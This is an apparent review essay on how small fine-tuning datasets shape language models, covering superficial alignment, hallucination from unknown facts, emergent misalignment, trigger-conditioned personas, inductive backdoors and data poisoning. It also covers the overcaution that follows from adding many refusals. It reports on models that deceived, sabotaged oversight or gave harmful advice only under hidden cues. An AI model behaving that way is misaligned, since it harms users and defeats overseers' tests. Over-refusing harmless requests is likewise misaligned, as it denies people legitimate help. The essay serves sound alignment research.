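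This is good evidence that a model can master the format of a task long before it masters the task itself. It is weaker evidence that the extra examples taught new reasoning, since, as Raghavendra and colleagues mention, they may have made an existing ability more reliable. Larger datasets also meant longer training. With three passes through the data and the batch sizes used, 100 examples gave 150 updates and 7,500 gave about 1,400. Training for longer on the same 100 examples would have helped to separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more updates.

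### How much of alignment is superficial?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part of what chat models learn. At each step, a language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers $h$. A final matrix $W$ then turns $h$ into a score for every possible next token. The researchers kept the base model's other layers fixed and added an adjustment to the final matrix:

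$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

Chen and colleagues trained an adjustment, $\Delta W$, to make a base model's token probabilities match those of an aligned version of the same model. The adjustment can change which words the model chooses, but not how it processes the text before choosing them. They call whatever the adjustment can reproduce superficial knowledge.

Each cell in the table gives results for the base model, the base model with the adjustment, and the fully aligned model, in that order. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness with questions about common misconceptions. AdvBench tests safety with harmful questions, and its column shows how often a model judge gave the answer the worst possible rating.

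| Model | Mathematics solved | Truthful, informative answers | Most harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7%, 14.0%, 23.0% | 34%, 66%, 68% | 66%, 0%, 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6%, 22.6%, 32.4% | 23%, 55%, 71% | 80%, 0%, 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4%, 27.7%, 44.0% | 33%, 64%, 75% | 92%, 12%, 6% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8%, 67.0%, 72.3% | 40%, 65%, 74% | 29%, 0%, 0% |

The adjustment reproduced nearly all of the improvement in safety and removed toxic answers from all four models. It reproduced 67% to 94% of the improvement in truthfulness but only 25% to 62% of the improvement in mathematics.

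In one printed example, the Llama base model was asked for the total cost of some pastries and added three prices without multiplying them by the quantities. With the adjustment, it set out the right steps and calculated 204, 160 and 330 correctly, but gave their sum as 894. The aligned model gave the correct total, 694. The adjustment matched the aligned model almost perfectly over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer and less well after that. An opening such as "To find the total cost" led the model towards a better method but did not prevent the error in addition.

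"Superficial" here refers to where the change takes place, and the change may still involve a lot of information. In Llama 2 7B, the final matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers. Chen and colleagues also trained and tested the adjustment on the same four benchmarks, though with different questions. None of the tests counted refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused too much could still have a perfect safety score.

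On safety, the result partly supports Zhou and colleagues. If changing the final matrix is enough to make a model refuse harmful questions while still answering mathematical ones, the base model's earlier layers must already represent the two kinds of question differently.

### What good examples leave open

*MetaAI*, the forum post that called the LIMA paper misleading, anticipated Raghavendra and colleagues' criticism that preference ratings are not enough. Its author complained that Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks, and that counting ties made LIMA look better than it was, since it beat GPT-4 outright in only 18% of comparisons. They had also written most of the 30 safety prompts themselves and had not tested the rival models on them, which made LIMA's 80% safety score hard to interpret.

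The author also argued that average preference is the wrong measure of safety. A chatbot that gives slightly better answers than its rival but abuses the user 10% of the time could win most comparisons and still be the worse product.

Commenters defended parts of the evaluation. One pointed out that several benchmarks the author listed measure abilities that alignment training should not be expected to improve. Another thought human ratings were generally better than benchmarks, which may be badly designed or leak into the training data, and noted that GPT-4 was especially hard to compete with. These replies are reasonable, but the later benchmark results for LIMA-trained models were poor enough to justify the author's main complaint.

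The post also argues on theoretical grounds that good demonstrations can't show whether a model is imitating an honest writer or a deceptive one who behaves well until there is a reason not to. A base model can imitate many kinds of writer, and these two would give the same good answers. By Bayes' rule, if both are equally likely to produce every example, the odds between them stay the same however many examples there are. The examples do count against openly harmful writers, who would probably have answered differently.

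The author thought RL could avoid this problem because it no longer trains the model to predict what a writer would say. But a model that behaves well throughout training would also score well in RL. Either method can discourage bad behaviour only if the training includes situations that would bring it out, or if the model generalises from the situations it does see.

One commenter objected that the superficial alignment hypothesis was never a promise to eliminate bad answers. The author conceded that Zhou and colleagues had not said what they meant by aligning a model "sufficiently", and might have been satisfied with 80% safe answers. Another commenter said that "99.7% aligned" could mean either that 99.7% of answers are good, which leaves 3,000 bad ones in every million, or that the model has a 99.7% chance of being safe whatever anyone asks it. LIMA's tests measure only the share of good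 answers.

### Demonstrations that teach a model to guess

Correct demonstrations can also make a model less truthful, as OpenAI co-founder John Schulman explained in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. Suppose one demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*, and another gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model has already learned the genre, the first trains it to answer from what it has learned. If it has never come across the spin-off, the second trains it to answer without the information. Both answers are correct, so the person writing them can't tell which habit each one teaches.

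Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* raised a similar concern in 2021 about training on demonstrations by people with knowledge the model lacks. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added that copying another model's "I don't know" answers does not solve the problem. The two models have different knowledge, so the one being trained may learn to decline questions it could have answered.

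A commenter on Goldberg's essay was unconvinced, because in OpenAI's InstructGPT study the supervised models made things up less often than the base models or those trained with RL. Another replied that the supervised models' advantage over RL appeared only at the largest model size. Neither point settled whether unfamiliar facts in the training data cause models to make things up.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2. They asked the base model each question 170 times, using ten prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

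The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it got more of the test questions wrong. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship as

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a fraction of the whole dataset, and $u$ is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the dataset is known and the model has learned only that half, the formula gives 40.6%. Once it has learned the other half too, accuracy falls to 36.4%. Stopping early therefore avoided most of the harm. When the researchers trained only on unknown facts for 50 epochs, the model's accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fell to 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when they stopped early.

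Training on facts that the model sometimes got right gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training only on facts it knew firmly. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that although most knowledge comes from pretraining, fine-tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of examples affects how well the model uses what it knows.

Learning to guess may not be the only cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the errors to new facts interfering with stored ones. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about a place called "Loc_fcfb42" did not have this effect. If the model were only learning to guess, the meaningless name should have caused as many mistakes.

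Even when fine-tuning adds a fact, the model may not be able to use it. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining. It answered 65% of the questions it had trained on, but only 37% of questions that required one further step, such as naming the father of a singer in the news. A model they had first trained to combine facts scored 81% and 55%. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports up to 80% accuracy on questions resembling the training data, but 0% on new entities with uncommon names.

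### Writing answers that the model can support

Gekhman and colleagues used short factual questions, but hand-written demonstrations usually have longer answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the idea on 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant, an open dataset written by members of the public. They split each answer into claims and asked the base model five questions about each factual claim, asking each one twice. They removed a claim if too few of the replies supported it or too many contradicted it. A language model then rewrote the answer, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

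By this test, about a fifth of the factual claims were unknown to Qwen 3 4B. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims made by the model trained on the original answers and 56.2% of those made by the other. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. But supported claims also fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561, because the model trained on the rewritten answers declined to write 252 of the biographies, while the other declined four.

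A well-researched handwritten answer can be a bad demonstration if it contains facts the base model doesn't know. Before including a fact, the writer can ask the model about it in several ways. If the model can't recall it, the writer can leave it out or put the source text in the prompt, so that the model learns to use information it has been given. A dataset checked against one model may need to be checked again before it is used to train a smaller one. Prompts that need few specialist facts reduce the amount of checking, and they are often enough to teach tone or how to treat people.

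The writer can also use "I don't know" as the answer in examples about facts the model doesn't know. When Gekhman and colleagues did this with half of their examples, the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but its accuracy on those was 61.8%, compared with 43.0% when it answered every question. Across all the questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% and correct answers from 43% to 36%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

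### Is manner enough for honesty and refusals?

Defenders of small datasets can accept much of this and reply that they mainly want to teach manner. They don't expect a thousand examples about tone and refusals to improve a model's arithmetic. Gudibande and colleagues also saw value in imitation, because their models became less toxic as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did.

This reply works only partly for honesty. A few examples can teach a model the manner of honesty, such as using phrases like "I'm not sure". But a model that uses them everywhere is no more honest than one that never does, because honesty also depends on whether what the model says matches what it knows. Schulman similarly argued that demonstrations can teach a model to express uncertainty, but that it needs RL to learn when to do so.

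An experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that demonstrations can also teach a model something about when to refuse. They made three training sets, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The ordinary answers contained only facts the model knew in the first set, only facts it didn't know in the second, and equal numbers of both in the third. The model declined 214 of the 500 biographies after training on known facts only, 13 after training on the mixed set, and four after training on unknown facts only. A likely reason is that refusals help the model learn when to decline only if the other demonstrations don't show it answering questions beyond its knowledge.

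The model trained on rewritten answers still often refused when it shouldn't have. In one test that mixed real questions with questions about things that don't exist, it refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary training. But its refusals of answerable questions also rose, from about 24% to 47%. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for creative writing, where there was no fact to get wrong.

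When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on LIMA's examples, the models did poorly at refusing dangerous requests. Refusal should be an easier case for the defenders, since Chen and colleagues could reproduce it by changing only the final matrix. The table shows how often each model gave the most harmful kind of answer on AdvBench.

| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | URIAL prompt | Developer's aligned version |
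|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66% | 84% | 7% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 82% | 5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 68% | 10% | 6% |
| Qwen 3B | 29% | 17% | not listed | 0% |

LIMA's dataset has only 13 safety examples, and nearly all the others show an assistant doing what the user asked. Learning that manner may have made Llama 2 7B more willing to help with harmful requests as well. The URIAL prompt, which includes a safety instruction and a refusal, did much better. LIMA's poor results therefore show only that learning a helpful manner does not also teach a model to refuse, and they don't rule out teaching refusals with a small dataset. A manner of refusing is also not enough when a user only implies the harm, as in the request about the neighbour's dog, because the model first has to work out what the user intends.

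## The case that a small dataset can change a model's whole character

Training on a small dataset can change more than a model's manner. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied in answer to factual questions, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. They called this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad answers.

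One explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining. To predict text by doctors, swindlers and fictional villains, it has to learn how each of them tends to write and what they tend to want. Fine-tuning may then strengthen whichever character would most plausibly have written the examples. Zhou and colleagues also thought of fine-tuning as selection, but of a style rather than a character. If fine-tuning selects a character, it changes the model's opinions and aims as well as its style, so a small dataset can have effects that the people who wrote it never planned.

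### Six thousand flawed programs

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), its answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, and advocating the eradication of humanity.

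Most answers were still harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original study found 20% of answers misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the same eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a version trained on secure code. Alignment also varied widely by question. When someone offered the model a wish, its average alignment score was 66%, compared with 98% for the secure version. When someone said they felt bored, the scores were 95% and 97%.

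The model still refused 98% of harmful requests, about the same share as before, but it had become less truthful. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 63.5%, compared with 83.0% for the version trained on secure code.

Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for educational purposes. This model did not become misaligned in their tests, so the insecure code alone could not explain the effect. The new requests changed what each answer implied about the assistant, because hiding a flaw from someone who trusts you suggests a different character from helping someone teach a class.

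Later work weakened the evidence from this control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found significant misalignment when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

Betley and colleagues also found less misalignment when they used fewer distinct examples and repeated them to keep the number of updates the same.

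### Ninety harmless facts

Six thousand examples is more than most people would write by hand. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) reported similar effects from much smaller datasets. None of the examples in the table below would look harmful to someone checking them one at a time.

| Training data | Examples | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated names of birds | 208 | Behaves as if it were the 19th century |
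| Personal facts that match Hitler's life | 90 | Takes on Hitler's persona |
| Israeli dishes, with dates in 2027 | 400 | Favours Israel when the date is 2027 or 2028 |

The bird examples were requests to name a species, answered with names naturalists no longer use. After training, the model mentioned the telegraph as a recent invention. The Hitler examples included a liking for Wagner, which millions of people share. In the version Domingues and colleagues collected, the persona appears when the prompt includes a request for the same unusual answer format as the training examples.

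Facts that are each true of many people can together identify one person. If each answer were true of one person in three, and the answers were independent, only about one person in 3.5 billion would match a given set of 20. A model that learned Hitler's biography in pretraining can therefore predict all 90 answers better by treating Hitler as the speaker. The violent opinions come from what the model had already learned about him.

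The same few hundred examples can change one model's persona but may do almost nothing to another's. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Betley and colleagues found a broad 19th-century persona in GPT-4.1, a much weaker effect in an open-weight model, and no significant effect in Qwen3 8B.

### How OpenAI traced the change

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They first tested whether it occurred only with training on computer code. They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training on the wrong answers from any field caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make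 money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activations (the numbers it produces for each token) as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

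They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, because they thought the representations that matter for generalisation would form during pretraining. They then ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o and through versions trained on wrong answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. This gave them 1,000 candidates.

A feature might become more active as a side effect of misalignment without causing it. To test for this, the researchers used steering, which changes a feature directly while the model is writing. For activations $h$ and a feature with direction $d$, they substituted

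$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

at every token. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. They adjusted $\alpha$ for each feature so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They ended up with ten features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when strengthened. Weakening these features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The most powerful of the ten was the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. It is also active on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a role. Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The change in this feature alone separated every aligned model in the comparison from every misaligned one. Several of the others concerned sarcasm, including satirical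 bad advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training on bad answers changes the model broadly because it strengthens a character who gives bad advice. Strengthening this character lowers the loss by making the bad answers in the dataset more probable, but it also makes other bad behaviour more likely, because the model associates that behaviour with the same character. When the team used RL to train reasoning models to give bad answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes referred to such a character, in one case as a "bad boy persona".

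The RL experiments also support the idea that the model already had this character. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, but rewards were still enough to make the model misaligned. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

A single toxic persona explains only part of the bad behaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Different datasets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and none matched the effect of any one feature.

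A change can also show up in a model's internal features before ordinary tests detect it. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The toxic persona feature became more active when as few as 5% of the answers (300 examples) were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

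### Undoing the change with a few good examples

If fine-tuning only strengthens one existing character over another, it should be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice, with four examples per update. After 35 updates, its misalignment score was 0.5% with health advice and 0.1% with secure code, where the score came from a single ambiguous answer.

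The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, and 35 updates of four examples each would make 140. By any of these counts, a small number of good answers removed nearly all the misalignment the test could detect, even when those answers came from another field.

The repair was less complete on other tests. In a wider set of bad behaviours, all became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 updates. The model trained on health advice had stopped giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, but it was still more likely to write insecure code, its original task, than the model trained on secure code.

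Wang and colleagues warn that their results apply only to this kind of misalignment and do not mean that light fine-tuning can fix every bad behaviour. They also studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, yet it scored zero on their main misalignment test, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the problem.

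### Did the good answers work because they were longer?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to switch Qwen2.5 14B back and forth by training it on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. They used 6,000 pairs of answers. At regular intervals during training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had a model judge score the answers.

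In the first experiments, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment. The model then stayed aligned even when the researchers went back to training it on the risky advice.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

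In Rao and colleagues' experiments, the difference in length seems to explain the lasting protection against renewed misalignment, but the results do not show that it explains the quick recovery. They write in their abstract that rapid re-alignment largely disappears after controlling for length, and in their discussion they also attribute it mostly to length. But they still describe a trend of re-alignment in the caption to their graph for the matched data, and in the results section they say only that a re-aligned model could become misaligned again.

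The experiment used one model and one main dataset, so it does not overturn OpenAI's results with GPT-4o. But it shows that a dataset can have a large effect through a property that nobody meant to vary. Anyone comparing good examples with bad ones should match their length, and probably their layout and tone, before attributing a difference to values.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem with re-alignment. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Even after 10,000 good examples, models that passed the standard tests could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained code-related cues.

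One such cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the original training data. The researchers used the same cue to test models trained on mixtures of insecure code and good conversation.

| Model | Ordinary questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
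| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models can learn conditional personas, which appear only in certain contexts. The model learned from the good examples when to behave well, but its bad character could still appear in other contexts. This limits the claim that a small dataset changes a model's whole character, but a conditional change is also harder to detect.

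A behaviour may spread further when the training context is closer to the model's usual character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers added an instruction such as "Competitor" or "Playful Mentor" to the training prompts. They first trained some models to write the same way under that instruction as they did by default. When these models were then taught a new behaviour under the same instruction, it spread more widely than in models that skipped the first step, in all nine conditions. For cheating under the Competitor instruction, the first step reduced a measure of how confined the behaviour was to its training context from 34.6 points to 2.0.

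Most hand-written datasets show the model in its usual assistant role. If this result applies to them, their effects should generalize more easily than the effects of examples that give the model an unusual role.

### Stopping before the behaviour spreads

Schreiber and Goldstein think emergent misalignment is mostly a result of training for too long. They tested 12 open models at intervals during training on insecure code. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and three others in one. For each affected run, they found the last point at which the model was not significantly worse than one trained on secure code.

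Because each update used 128 new examples, this point also shows how many insecure programs the model had seen.

| Model | Last safe update, out of about 40 | Examples seen | Share of the coding task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | 8 | 1,024 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B, run 1 | 24 | 3,072 | 97% |
| Qwen3 235B, run 2 | 12 | 1,536 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 3,584 | 87% |
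| Qwen3 30B base | 32 | 4,096 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 36 | 4,608 | 98% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the coding skill without measurable misalignment. The number of examples seen is only a rough guide to the dataset size needed, because a full run on 1,000 examples would use a different learning-rate schedule and perhaps several passes over the data. A model may also have been affected even if the difference was not significant.

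Early stopping did much worse with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average about 39% of the way through training, and none could keep 90% of the task skill without becoming misaligned. Bad medical advice is closer than insecure code to the test questions about harm and safety, so it may be harder for a model to learn the advice without also giving harmful answers to those questions.

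Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service could not stop training at an arbitrary point, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein tried a learning rate of 3% of the default. The lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Does less spread just mean less learning?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about changing the training settings. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared on that subject and on others. The two rates followed the approximate relationship

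$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate on the training subject, $p_{\text{other}}$ is the rate on another subject, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each pair of subjects. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha$ is −0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would then give unsafe household advice 49% of the time. If shorter training reduces the medical rate to 50%, the household rate falls to 21%, but only because the model has learned less of the unsafe behaviour.

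Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the use of LoRA affected how often models showed the trained behaviour, but mostly didn't change how its rate on other subjects related to its rate on the training subject. Training only three late layers changed that relationship more. Once models had learned to give unsafe advice well, those trained this way gave it less often on other subjects than models that gave it equally often on the training subject. Sycophancy showed no such reduction and was about as common on other subjects as on the training subject.

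The disagreement with Schreiber and Goldstein may come from the data. Mukherjee and colleagues trained on advice and did not test insecure code, where early stopping had worked best. Early stopping failed on medical advice, as their relationship would lead one to expect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that models usually became more misaligned as their training loss fell. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice better than another run but stayed better aligned. In comparisons using at least 200 test questions, the largest alignment advantage they found for such a run was about four points out of 100, so none of these schedules was a practical way to teach the narrow task without the broad change.

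Zhang and colleagues also asked why some questions produce worse answers than others. The model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards. Questions that the model represented similarly to the training prompts also tended to change in a similar direction. This suggests that the spread of fine-tuning's effects depends partly on which situations the model already represents as similar, which a person choosing test prompts by subject may not be able to see.

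### How much of the character changes?

Domingues and colleagues replaced the single misalignment rate with separate measurements of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They trained eight open models on each of 13 bad datasets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

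where $r$ is the rate of bad answers. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, $\Delta$ is 0.5, because the model has moved half of the way from its starting point to the worst possible rate.

The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The two newest models changed least, although Qwen3.8 may have changed so little because its design prevents LoRA from adjusting much of the model. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence.

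Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights.

Models with the same overall rate often behaved badly in different ways. Among pairs with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on those questions but increased discrimination by 0.18. "Character" is therefore a loose description of what changes, because a dataset can affect several traits at once without replacing the whole personality.

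### What this means for someone writing good examples

A writer can reasonably infer that a model may learn from what the examples have in common, including patterns no single example reveals. Checking examples one at a time would not have exposed the Hitler dataset. The writer also needs to read the whole set and ask what sort of person would have given all these answers. For instance, if every answer praises the user's question, that person is a flatterer, even if the answers cover different subjects.

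Fine-tuning on correct, well-intentioned answers can still make a model misaligned. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, which caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted answers. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only five to ten updates on harmless human-written datasets. By contrast, when Domingues and colleagues trained models on good answers to the same prompts as their bad answers, misalignment stayed near zero. Human writing may disrupt a trained assistant more because it differs more from what the assistant would have written, but these studies did not test that explanation.

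The LIMA dataset also included highly rated forum answers, but Zhou and colleagues were training a base model, which had no earlier safety training to lose. The chemistry result therefore does not show that their answers did harm, but it is a reason to test for unexpected effects when adding human-written examples to a model that already behaves well.

The experiments do not show that good examples spread as far as bad ones. The models trained on correct answers started out well behaved, so they had almost no room to improve on a test that counts malicious answers. The quick re-alignment of GPT-4o is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had already trained that model extensively to be a good assistant. The good examples only had to restore the character it had before it was trained on insecure code. A writer who starts from a base model, or wants an assistant with unusual values,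 may have no such character to restore. Experiments that deliberately train good values are a better guide to how far those values spread.

A writer also can't turn these percentages into a safe number of mistakes. Five per cent of 6,000 examples is 300, while 5% of 80 is four. None of these experiments established whether four bad answers among 76 good ones would have the same effect. Checking every example is practical in a dataset this small, and Wang and colleagues recommend prioritising checks on data used near the end of training, when developers usually add small curated datasets.

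The tests should include both unrelated subjects and prompts that resemble the training data in format or topic. Unrelated questions can reveal a trait that has spread everywhere, but the model that gave bad answers about a fishing trip would have passed them.

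## How many examples each kind of behaviour needs

Supporters of the three views would disagree about how many examples a behaviour needs, how far it generalises beyond them, and whether it lasts through later training. The number of examples is the easiest of these to measure. If pretraining has already taught the model what it needs, a small dataset should be enough for most behaviours, and adding examples should soon stop helping. If the examples teach only manner, tone and layout should stop improving early while accuracy keeps rising. If fine-tuning selects a character, a few examples could change many behaviours at once, provided they point clearly to one character.

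### Why "how few" has no single answer

The number depends on the score someone wants. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted a curve to Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics, and solving it for the number of demonstrations $D$ needed to reach a score of $P$ per cent gives

$$D = \left(\frac{P}{19.47}\right)^{7.66}$$

A score of 40% takes about 250 demonstrations, 50% takes about 1,400 and 60% takes about 5,500. Whether a few hundred examples are enough therefore depends on the target score.

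The number of examples needed also depends on the behaviour. In the poisoning experiments on models of different sizes, a few hundred malicious documents were enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites this result but suggests that a general trait, such as compassion for animals, may need more data.

Counting examples can hide large differences in the amount of text. LIMI, a dataset for training agents, has only 78 demonstrations, but they average 42,400 tokens each, for a total of 3.3 million. That is more than four times as many as in LIMA's 1,000 examples. The four customer datasets that O'Neill and colleagues used at Baseten had 5,000 examples each, yet answers in one were around 20 times as long as in another. Token counts are not a reliable measure either, since the models improved less on the datasets with longer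 answers.

A third option is to count the distinct situations that the examples cover. A hundred rewordings of one request may teach a model less than ten different requests would, and one long demonstration can cover several situations. For example, a sample request in the LIMI paper asks for a board game in five stages, from drawing the board to programming a strong opponent.

### Hundreds of refusals, and then too many

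In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset plus 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. The safety prompts came from people who had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the new answers, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked. As few as 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, according to a model trained to score harm, and 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

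Adding many safety examples also made the model overcautious. Bianchi and colleagues asked 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 safety examples, the model treated more than half of them as unsafe. A developer who measured only harmful answers would have missed this problem and seen no reason to stop adding refusals.

The number at which this happens probably depends on what else is in the dataset. Nearly all the added prompts were hostile, so a word like "kill" may have come before a refusal far more often than before a helpful answer. Some of the 2,000 examples could have been harmless requests that used the same words, with full answers. The share of safety examples also rose with their number, from 0.5% of the dataset to 9%, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Two thousand refusals among a million ordinary answers might have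 a different effect.

The form of the prompts mattered as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues had rewritten the original questions as instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. When they trained on the questions instead, the model complied with harmful instructions more often. An equal mixture of the two worked better than questions alone. A few hundred examples in one form may therefore teach a model less than their number suggests.

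### A personal style from seven examples

Teaching a model to write like one person can take far fewer examples. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) trained a separate version of Mistral 7B Instruct for each of 20 authors, using seven pieces of that author's writing. The writing included emails, blog posts and news articles.

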